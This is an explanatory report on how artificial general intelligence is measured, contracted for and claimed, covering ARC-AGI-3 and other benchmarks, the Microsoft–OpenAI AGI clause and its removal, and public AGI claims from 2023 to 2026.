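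When the benchmark came out, the best model scored 0.5%. By September, according to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

The AGI Society also reports that the foundation warned against treating even a saturated ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI. The warning follows from how the foundation chooses its tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that every version is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". A low score therefore reveals something that people can learn and the system can't, but a system with a perfect score has closed that gap only on these particular games, and many other skills may remain untested.

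A perfect score can also come from preparation. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying moves that people had made. The foundation keeps the other 110 games private and uses only those for official scores.

### The Metaculus question

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) invites people to forecast the date on which someone first publicly describes a system that meets a list of criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, lists them as follows:

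- The system can reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges talk to it and to people and try to tell which is which. The judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine, and can use images and audio as well as text.
- Given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it can assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent.
- It answers at least 90% of questions correctly on average across the subjects in a large set of knowledge tests, and at least 75% in every subject.
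- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

A single unified system has to do all of this. For example, it should be able to report on its progress while building the car, so a chatbot bundled with a separate robot controller wouldn't qualify.

The two-hour Turing test, with a judge who is trying to catch the machine, is harder than the usual version because it gives the machine far more chances to make a mistake. In a study described in IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, people talked for five minutes with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and picked the AI as the human 73% of the time.

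Since a system must meet every criterion, the forecast date depends on whichever takes longest. A system that could do every office job but couldn't build the car would not resolve the question. Someone who expects AI to transform office work in 2028 and robots to lag by five years should forecast 2033, even though the economic effects would begin much earlier.

Metaculus combines the forecasts and reports a median. In February 2025 the median was April 2030, so forecasters as a group thought AGI was as likely to arrive before then as after. They gave a 25% chance of arrival before October 2026 and a 25% chance of arrival after April 2038, so the middle half of the forecast covered more than 11 years. By March 2026 the median had moved to September 2032, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

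A median can also differ greatly from an average. If three people forecast 2028, 2030 and 2100, the median is 2030 but the average is about 2053. Manifold displays an "expected" year, about 2036 on its copy of the question, and a few very late forecasts can make such a figure years later. Someone comparing the two sites could therefore think their forecasters disagree when the sites are only summarizing the forecasts differently.

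### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to an economic definition. It tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. Human judges compare an agent's work with the freelancer's, and the agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

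The index compares an agent's work with that of a professional who was paid for the same job, while OpenAI's Charter leaves open which humans AI should be compared with. The index is also harder to pass by luck than a test based on making a fortune once, because an agent has to succeed on many separate projects.

But a score above 50% would not show that a system can do most economically valuable work. Suppose projects like these make up a fifth of all paid work. A system that matched professionals on half of them would have shown it could do a tenth of paid work, and the index does not measure the rest. Many jobs also involve managing colleagues, dealing with unexpected problems or being responsible for something over several years, none of which fits easily into a project that a freelancer hands over. The Charter also requires systems to outperform people, whereas the index counts a draw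 as a success.

Hendrycks and colleagues object more generally to defining AGI by economic value, pointing out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being intelligent. This is a good objection to a definition based on profit, but a weaker one to the index, because an agent needs a range of skills to complete many different projects.

### Do the tests measure what they are supposed to?

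A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A spelling test given over a bad phone line lacks it, because some children will misspell words they misheard. Critics of ARC-AGI-3 suspect a similar problem, that models fail because they are bad at reading grids rather than slow to learn.

The most direct evidence comes from *DiG-bench* (2026), which introduces five games that imitate public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official benchmark, completed every level of all five, and humans were no longer more efficient. Khoja and Hiscott describe similar results with older puzzles. When an engineer enlarged ARC puzzles without changing their logic, models did much worse. On a visual IQ test, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given descriptions of the puzzles instead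 of pictures.

The foundation's own experiments suggest the opposite. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness built by researchers at Duke University. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as clear evidence that models can perceive the grids well enough but lacked a good strategy. However, the harness let the model write code to search and transform its record of past moves, and that code may have helped the model perceive the grids, which weakens the inference.

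The text games have their own limits. There were only five, and they imitated the public games, which are easier than the private ones. Their makers also couldn't reproduce spatial puzzles in text. Difficulty with perception is probably part of the reason early scores were low, but these experiments don't show how large a part.

The foundation describes its games as 100% solvable by humans, but a game could qualify even if only two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. The human baseline for each level leaves out everyone who failed it, so a system that matches the baseline on every level does better than a typical member of the public would.

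ARC Prize defends the games by arguing that they require what real tasks require. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes them as a lowest common denominator of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. This supports using the games to find weaknesses, because a system that can't cope with a simple unfamiliar game may well struggle in an unfamiliar job. But success at the games is much weaker evidence that a system would succeed in the job, which also requires knowledge, language and judgement about people.

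The Hendrycks score is based on tests that psychologists designed for people. A person who does well on a few short memory tasks probably has a good memory in general and reasons well too. AI systems don't follow this pattern. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in long-term memory storage, which would be extraordinary in a person. An AI system's success on a task may therefore show little beyond its ability to do that task.

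Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about "capability contortions", in which a system uses one ability to cover for the lack of another. For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a long record of earlier conversations. They consider this expensive and unlikely to work for tasks that take weeks. Under an economic definition of AGI, the workaround would still count if it worked, just as an employer might accept a worker who relies on a diary to remember appointments.

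### Saturation and moving thresholds

ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years as a difficult benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 went from scores below 1% to scores above 60% in about six months.

Some of the progress on the first two versions may have come from training on similar puzzles. Developers can have a model generate puzzles like the public ones, solve them and learn from the correct solutions, millions of times over. The foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not, because Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour numbering while solving a puzzle, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering. This shows that the model had been trained on a good deal of ARC material, but not how much that raised its score. The foundation deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones.

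Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that are run by organisations independent of the labs and that add new questions every month or generate them during the test. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues instead specifies tasks and gives examples, without a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can use the best tests available at the time and reword questions that a model may have seen. But two careful evaluators could give the same model different totals, and a company could choose the higher one.

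The foundation has changed its tests, but its definition has stayed much the same since 2019. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmarks, describes each version as a response to limitations exposed by progress on the previous one. Replacing a test still invites the complaint that its makers are moving the goalposts, and the foundation accepts that it is measuring a moving target.

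Under this approach, no score marks the arrival of AGI. The foundation could always design another set of games, and would naturally stop when it could no longer find any that people learn easily and AI systems don't. That could be a sensible way to recognise AGI in retrospect, but it would be of little use to an investor or a court that needed a date.

### Who sets and changes the rules

Aguilera Briones argues that a definition fit for public use must make explicit which people the system is compared with, on which tasks, and under what conditions, and that all definitions should go through the same assessment, whoever proposed them. The paper sorts definitions by what counts as an achievement under each. On that basis, a Hendrycks score and an ARC score measure different things, so it would make no sense to average them or ask which is more accurate.

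Each test has gaps when judged by these requirements. Hendrycks and colleagues name a well-educated adult as their standard, but explain elsewhere that a score of 100% represents mastery of everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies. The ARC Prize Foundation defines its human baseline precisely, but the choice of harness changed Astra's score by 37 points. The foundation uses a standard harness because it believes a future AGI shouldn't need task-specific help from people. It is less clear whether preserving a model's own reasoning between moves counts as such help.

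The Metaculus criteria may have changed since the question opened. Manifold's copy requires at least 75% in every subject of the knowledge tests, but the copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 requires only the 90% average. A system that averaged 95% but got 60% in law would fail under Manifold's version and pass under Longterm Wiki's, so forecasts made under the two versions are for slightly different events.

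According to Manifold, the question can be settled in any of three ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all the criteria, a committee of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses can decide by majority vote, or the developers can make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system could meet the criteria. A lab could therefore settle the question with a believable claim about its own model, even if nobody had watched the model build the car.

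## What happened when Microsoft and OpenAI put AGI in a contract?

From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI never declared that it had. The companies twice changed how they would determine whether OpenAI had reached AGI, then agreed on payment terms that did not depend on it.

### The 2019 partnership

Microsoft agreed in July 2019 to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest another $1 billion. In return it got exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, according to GeekWire, which read more than 200 court documents about the partnership. OpenAI's announcement limited the licence to "some of our pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the AGI clause to this phrase.

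The 36-page contract became public only in 2026, as a trial exhibit. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition, which is almost word for word the one in OpenAI's Charter and just as open to interpretation.

OpenAI's board had the power to declare AGI, and GeekWire reports that a declaration would have cut Microsoft off from future models. Willison describes a larger loss, in which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have ended. GeekWire's account better fits the 2019 announcement, because a licence for pre-AGI technology, as described there, would still cover the models that came before AGI.

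Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision at the time, according to The Information, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Their emails from early 2018 suggest the same. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote that he had visited OpenAI a year earlier and saw no "immediate breakthrough in AGI". The clause must have looked like a minor concession, but Microsoft had much more to lose from it after investing about $13 billion and building products on OpenAI's models.

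### The $100 billion threshold

A later agreement in 2023 added a financial test. The Information revealed it in December 2024, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. In the passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems "have the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits would total about $100 billion, according to the documents.

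Neither company had disclosed the 2023 agreement, so this wording is a news report's paraphrase of investor documents and may differ from the contract. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents the $100 billion requirement as an addition to the earlier definition. On that reading, a system would have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also be able to generate that amount.

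OpenAI could meet the threshold before earning the $100 billion, because a system needed only the "ability" to generate it. Short summaries often leave out that word. Suppose a new system made $3 billion for investors in its first year, and its profits were doubling annually. If the doubling continued, the total would pass $100 billion in the sixth year. OpenAI could argue after one year that the system already had the ability, Microsoft could reply that growth would slow, and a judge would have to choose between the two forecasts.

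The $100 billion figure reflected OpenAI's structure at the time, which capped how much investors could make. The threshold protected investors because OpenAI could not claim AGI until its systems could earn enough to pay them in full. Microsoft probably had the most at stake. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that the company's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, which suggests that most of the $100 billion may have been Microsoft's.

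OpenAI was losing money in 2024 and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the financial threshold looked distant. Yet in 2025 its executives, including Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, according to OODA Loop's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. They may have thought their systems could already earn the required amount, or the board may have been able to make some kind of declaration without the threshold being met. Public accounts of the contract don't make clear which explanation is right.

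### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left, tried to use the AGI condition against the company. He sued in early 2024, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. His complaint, as Reason reproduces it, alleged that "GPT-4 is an AGI algorithm" and therefore outside the exclusive licence that Microsoft had obtained in September 2020. He made this allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that he believed it but did not know it first-hand.

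Musk's complaint said that GPT-4 reasoned better than the average human. The Decoder objected that benchmarks such as GAIA showed reasoning to be one of GPT-4's weaknesses. The contract's definition, still secret at the time, would have caused Musk more trouble, because GPT-4 mostly answered prompts and was hardly "highly autonomous". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, rejected Musk's claim in a memo to staff, according to Axios' *Memos* (2024). OpenAI thus had a legal reason to deny that it had achieved AGI, even though that was its goal, and Musk had a reason to say it had.

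Musk refiled the case in federal court a few months later. In the new complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*, he asked the court to rule on whether GPT-4, two later versions and OpenAI's other "next generation" language models were AGI. In its April 2025 response, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans", without mentioning autonomy or economically valuable work.

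The spring 2026 trial did not test Musk's argument. The Information reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical case" and that the issue was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. On May 18 the nine advisory jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026).

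Musk said he would appeal, The Free Press Journal reports. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when the time limit expired was a question of fact, and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer, according to Fortune (2026). No court has ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI.

### The October 2025 agreement

By 2025 each company needed the other's consent to a change it wanted. Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause. OpenAI wanted to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and the 2019 terms let Microsoft block changes to OpenAI's structure. GeekWire reports that financing led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of the year.

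They signed a new agreement on October 28. OpenAI (2025) summarised the terms that involved AGI:

- OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and would include models built after AGI, with safety guardrails.
- Microsoft's rights to research would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. "Research" meant the confidential methods used to develop models, and it included models meant only for internal use.
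- Microsoft's exclusive licence would last until AGI. So would the exclusive right of Azure, its cloud service, to offer OpenAI's models to software developers.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, with the payments spread over a longer period than before.
- Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, limits on computing power would apply, set well above what the leading models of the time had needed.

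If the panel verified AGI in 2027, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's methods for making the next model. It would keep its rights to model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code for running a model, because the research clause did not cover them.

A declaration of AGI now threatened Microsoft much less, since it could no longer end the company's access to new models. In OpenAI's text, the panel only verifies a declaration, although GeekWire describes the panel as making it. OpenAI could no longer declare AGI alone, but it could still prevent a verdict by not making a declaration.

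The companies did not name the panel's members, publish its criteria or define AGI, as The Decoder pointed out in *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. The restructuring also lifted the caps on Microsoft's returns, according to GeekWire. This removed the basis for the $100 billion threshold, because investors with uncapped returns have no "maximum total profits". The companies may have replaced the threshold with another test, but they did not publish one.

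### How the clause ended

Amazon's investment in OpenAI in February 2026 raised questions about whether Microsoft's terms had changed. In a joint statement on February 27, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it has been achieved remained the same, but they did not give the definition (OpenAI, 2026).

Two months later, on April 27, the companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same list of terms, which does not mention AGI or a panel. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

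| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032 | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive licence | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030 | Not mentioned |
| Verification of AGI | Independent panel | Not mentioned |

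Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both read the phrase about technology progress as the end of the AGI clause. The published terms support this reading, because the payments and the main licence have fixed end dates and Microsoft has no exclusive rights left for AGI to end. Only the October clause on research methods might still apply, since neither company has explained what became of it.

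### Amazon's $35 billion

OpenAI may have had another financial reason to declare AGI. Citing The Information, Reuters reported in *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (February 2026) that the companies were still negotiating terms under which Amazon would invest $15 billion upfront and another $35 billion if OpenAI went public or reached an AGI milestone.

Amazon's later filings confirm only part of this. They describe two events that can force Amazon to buy the remaining shares, according to a GeekWire article reproduced by Climateer Investing (2026). One is a notice from OpenAI that it has filed confidentially for an IPO. The other is a "Mandatory Funding Event", after which Amazon has five business days to buy the shares, but the public version doesn't define this event. GeekWire treats the link to AGI as speculation, and Altman has denied it, according to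 Mentat's *The $35 billion on five days' notice*.

The hidden milestone may no longer matter. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a confidential IPO filing in June. OpenAI could therefore require Amazon to pay by sending a notice, whatever its own models could do.

### Who gained from an early declaration?

The October 2025 terms gave OpenAI reasons to want AGI verified early, since verification would have let it stop sharing revenue, keep its research methods to itself and sell through other clouds. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue was 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and OpenAI's 2025 revenue was more than $20 billion. If the percentage applied to all of that revenue, a year's delay in verification would have cost OpenAI about $4 billion, and more as sales grew.

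Microsoft had reason to want AGI verified later rather than sooner, but its interests were mixed because it owned about 27% of OpenAI. For every dollar OpenAI stopped paying it, Microsoft would have recovered roughly 27 cents through its stake, ignoring taxes. It would have gained more if verified AGI had made OpenAI much more valuable.

OpenAI also had reasons to wait. If the panel had rejected a declaration, the company would have looked foolish to customers and investors. It still relied on Microsoft for computing power and had just agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The limits on Microsoft using OpenAI's technology to build its own AGI applied only before a declaration, so declaring AGI might have freed Microsoft to compete with OpenAI.

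The April agreement removed most of these incentives. When Brockman applied the term AGI to GPT-6 Astra in September, this did not change what OpenAI had to pay Microsoft, and he did not need a panel to agree. Altman had already returned to the term in June, less than a year after playing it down, when he set a goal of giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI".

### Why AGI made a poor contract term

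Contracts often depend on uncertain events. A company that licenses a new drug might promise its inventor $50 million if the regulator approves it. That promise is enforceable because approval has a date and someone outside the deal decides by known standards. Under the 2019 contract, one party's board would decide whether AGI had been achieved, using a definition that included the word "most" with no obvious way to measure it.

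Each later version fixed part of this problem. The $100 billion figure made the test numerical, but it measured earning power, which depends on prices and competitors as well as what a system can do. The panel moved the final decision outside OpenAI, but there were no published standards for making it. Fixed dates are easy to enforce because nobody has to decide what AGI is.

The companies could instead have written a benchmark into the contract, with an independent tester and a passing score. The result would have been clear, but the benchmark might have measured the wrong ability. Scores on a hard benchmark can climb within months, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. A system could have passed a benchmark that looked impossibly hard in 2019, ending Microsoft's rights years before any system could do most paid work.

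## Who claimed AGI before September 2026, and what became of the claims?

Researchers, executives and commentators announced AGI several times between 2023 and the summer of 2026, but no announcement won general agreement. News reports often lump together four kinds of statement: claims that an existing system was AGI, claims only to see early signs of it, forecasts that someone would build it soon, and a few remarks that were jokes or sales talk.

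### GPT-4 and a joke on Reddit

In March 2023, Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which concluded that GPT-4 could "reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). They took their idea of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists, which includes reasoning, planning and learning from experience, and required these abilities at about the human level or above. They found that GPT-4 often came close to human performance on many tasks in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields, but that it planned badly and could not learn from experience.

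Critics accused Microsoft of hyping GPT-4 for commercial reasons, according to Kahn, and even Sam Altman called the model "still flawed, still limited". Microsoft did stand to gain, but its researchers' conclusion was more cautious than their paper's title, and Altman's description is consistent with that conclusion. Morris and colleagues list the "sparks" view separately from the view that language models already are AGI. In his 2024 lawsuit, Musk went further than Microsoft's researchers and alleged that GPT-4 was AGI.

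In September 2023, Altman wrote "AGI has been achieved internally" on a Reddit forum about the future of AI. The Independent's *ChatGPT boss says he's created human-level AI, then says he's 'just memeing'* reports that he soon edited the post to add that he was "just memeing" and that OpenAI would not announce AGI in a Reddit comment. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally* explains that he was repeating a sentence an anonymous account called Jimmy Apples had posted on Twitter a week earlier. Altman gave no definition or evidence, and because he said he was joking, there is no claim to assess.

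### "Already here"

The first prominent claim that AGI had arrived came in October 2023. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, a Stanford computer scientist and former director of research at Google, argued that ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude had achieved "the most important parts" of AGI.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig judged the models by five forms of generality. The models could discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, handle images and sound as well as text, and work in dozens of languages. They could also follow instructions for tasks nobody had trained them to do. For example, a user could invent the word "equiantonyms" for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "light" and "heavy", and ask for more. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave this ability special weight because it extends a model's range beyond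 the tasks its engineers planned to any task a user can describe.

They compared the models of 2023 with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but people now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because users could program it to do almost any calculation. They expected people to recognise the 2023 models as the first AGI in the same way, decades later.

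Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, and the computer scientist Ernie Davis called Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay "an epic act of goal-post shifting" in their reply, *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023). The year before, after consulting Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, Marcus had published criteria for AGI that required reliability, which the models lacked. The essay had described the models as competent at almost any information task that people can do in words and that can be scored. Marcus and Davis answered that Marcus's nine-year-old was better than the models at multiplying five-digit numbers.

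Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already conceded that the models made simple arithmetic mistakes and invented court cases. They thought fixing every flaw would require a superintelligence, and that AGI should not have to meet that standard. This defence goes too far, since a model could stop inventing court cases without surpassing everyone at everything. Both sides knew the models had broad abilities but were unreliable. They disagreed about whether a system must be reliable to count as AGI.

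Marcus and Davis's second objection was that nobody can know which parts of AGI are the most important until someone has built it. People recognise ENIAC as a first step because later computers developed from it, but in 2023 language models could still have turned out to be a dead end.

Agüera y Arcas still defended the claim in September 2026. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains access to a much wider range of abilities. In human brains, language and reasoning are separate enough that some people who lose their language after an injury can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate the two so cleanly.

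### Claims about o1 and o3

In December 2024 OpenAI fully released o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Within days an employee, Vahid Kazemi, wrote on X that in his opinion OpenAI had already achieved AGI. He acknowledged that its models were not better than every human at every task, but thought they were "better than most humans at most tasks". Al-Sibai, writing in Futurism, considered this a convenient and unconventional definition. Kazemi's wording is close to that of OpenAI's Charter, but it leaves out autonomy and economic value, the two requirements that would have been hardest for o1 to meet. *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024) quotes him at greater length, including his reply to people who say that language models only follow recipes. He argued that the scientific method is itself a recipe, which is to observe, hypothesise and verify.

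On December 20, 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, its next reasoning model. It scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, the first of the ARC puzzle benchmarks, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. Some people immediately asked whether o3 was AGI, according to Fortune (2024), and François Chollet, who created the benchmark, said it was not.

Chollet gave his reasons in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). He would not call a system AGI as long as some tasks remained easy for people but hard for AI. He called o3's result a genuine breakthrough, but the model still failed some very easy puzzles, and he expected it to score below 30% on the next version of the test, on which a smart person would score over 95%. It was also expensive, at about $26 a puzzle on the cheaper setting and $4,560 on the other, whereas a person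 would do a puzzle for about $5.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version from the one it previewed in December 2024, so a claim of AGI based on the December score would have described a system that customers never received. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released version scored only 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting, and no more than 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

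On the day of o3's release in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote "I think it is AGI, seriously", in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025). He dismissed benchmarks and invited readers to ask the model many questions, then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He suggested that AGI might be like pornography, in that he knew it when he saw it. He did not expect share or bond prices to move much, because markets had already priced in rapid progress.

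Marcus replied the next day in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, objecting that Cowen had ignored all the existing definitions and had not explained why o3 met his standard when earlier models had not. He also collected errors from release day. In one addition test, o3 got only about 87% of the answers right, while ordinary software does addition perfectly.

In Marginal Revolution's *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), Cowen conceded that o3 made mistakes and that simple questions could trick it. He didn't mind if others refused to call it AGI, as long as they admitted that it beat people on a vast range of topics. His examples included explaining why a novelist's prose is electrifying and predicting how trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. Without the term AGI, he was still making a claim about o3's abilities that people could test, although questions like these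 have no answer key and an impressive answer may be wrong.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took a position between the two. He thought o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were credibly a "jagged AGI", superhuman in enough areas to change how people work but unreliable enough to need expert supervision (quoted in Willison, 2025). When asked simply whether they were AGI, he said he didn't know, because of the problems with the definition.

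### Altman's forecast

In January 2025, between the preview of o3 and its release, Altman wrote in *Reflections*, a post on his blog, that OpenAI was confident "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He expected that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and said OpenAI was turning its attention to superintelligence. This was a forecast and a claim to know how to build AGI, though many people took it as a claim that AGI had arrived. The post does not define AGI in this traditional sense or give evidence about the method.

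Two weeks later, rumours circulated that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI. Altman denied them on X: "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." He told followers to cut their expectations by a factor of 100 (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*). Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, added that plenty of research problems remained unsolved. Brown's statement is hard to reconcile with Altman's earlier claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, unless Altman meant only that OpenAI knew which problems to work on.

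TIME reported that Marcus rejected the idea that AGI was basically a solved problem. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman thought there was too much uncertainty for categorical declarations. Altman had also told Bloomberg that someone would probably develop AGI during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, and complained that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". He later suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central.

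### The comment in *Nature*

The most carefully argued claim that AGI had arrived appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, in an invited comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent.

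Chen and colleagues began with a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They required both breadth across subjects and real competence within them. According to Johnson, who described their argument for the University of California, they then sorted the evidence into three tiers:

- The first is about the level of a Turing test, with basic literacy and adequate conversation.
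- The expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads, problems at the level of a doctorate in several fields, and competent practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They judged that leading models had met the first two. They did not require the third, because hardly any humans meet it. They also rejected perfection as a requirement, since no human knows everything.

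Chen and colleagues base much of their case on fairness. They think we should judge machines as we judge strangers, whose intelligence we infer from conversation and behaviour without looking inside their heads. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected, in the discussion at Daily Nous, that behaviour is not enough. In principle, an enormous table that stored a suitable reply to every possible message would converse perfectly without understanding anything. Maudlin also thinks it is reasonable to use different evidence for humans and machines, just as a shopper who can usually recognise real fruit at a glance should look harder after learning that a nearby factory makes convincing fakes.

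Maudlin's table shows that intelligent behaviour does not prove intelligence, but not that language models resemble the table. Maudlin accepts that a real table of this kind might have to be larger than the visible universe. His objection also matters less for economic definitions, because an employer could use a system to do the accounts without knowing whether it understood them.

Daniel Story found a problem within the argument. Chen and colleagues define AGI by the tasks humans can do, but they call requiring a body an anthropocentric bias, even though some human cognitive tasks involve controlling one. They can use the words "almost all" to leave out movement. But unless they explain how much can be missing, a defender could use the same words to excuse any other weakness.

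They also answered the objection that a child learns a concept from a few examples, while a language model needs vast amounts of data. They replied that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This reply works if AGI is defined by what a system can do now, but not if it is defined by the ability to learn, because the player who needed one year would probably be better at a new game.

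*Turing cycles* (2026) raises another objection, that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". "General intelligence" is an everyday description that comes in degrees, whereas companies have attached missions, forecasts and a contract to "AGI". A reader could accept that current models have a good deal of general intelligence and still deny that they are what OpenAI set out to build.

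### Huang and the billion-dollar company

Jensen Huang claimed AGI much less formally in March 2026. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman calls his billion-dollar-company test a "ridiculous definition perhaps" of an AI that could essentially do Huang's job, and asks whether it is five, 10, 15 or 20 years away. Huang answers, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI."

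Fridman then asks whether an AI system could really run such a company, and Huang gives a weaker answer, "Possible". He cites the internet boom, when, he says, simple websites became valuable companies and then disappeared, and he thinks today's agents could build similar websites. He doesn't name a company that an AI has built, so his claim that AGI has arrived rests on something he thinks could happen.

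About two minutes later, Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". Fridman's definition had begun with an AI that could essentially do Huang's job, so Huang in effect rejected half of the definition he had just accepted. Kahn objects to the other half, building a successful business, because it may not require many of the abilities that most definitions of AGI include.

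Huang also sells the chips that AI companies need, and TechSpot (2026) writes that his claims sound like an attempt to sell more of them. This commercial interest is a reason to look for better evidence, though it doesn't make him wrong. On an earnings call in late August, he called the milestone senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, which sounds more like narrow AI.

By then people at OpenAI were also talking about AGI's arrival. In *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), an interview posted on August 4, the company's chief futurist suggested that society may already have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it. He was describing a gradual change in society, which is harder to date or disprove than a claim about one model.

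### Who moves the goalposts?

Claimants often suspect that critics raise the standard whenever a system meets it, while critics suspect that claimants choose a definition their system already meets. Checking where each standard came from is one way to test both suspicions.

| Statement | Kind | Standard for AGI | Source of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's researchers on GPT-4, 2023 | Early signs | Broad intelligence at the human level | Mostly a psychologists' statement from 1994 |
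| Altman on Reddit, 2023 | Joke | None | None |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | Arrival of the "most important parts" | Generality | Their own essay |
| Kazemi on o1, 2024 | Arrival | Better than most humans at most tasks | His own post |
| Altman's blog, 2025 | Forecast | AGI "as traditionally understood" | Not stated |
| Cowen on o3, 2025 | Arrival | Recognising it on sight | His own judgement |
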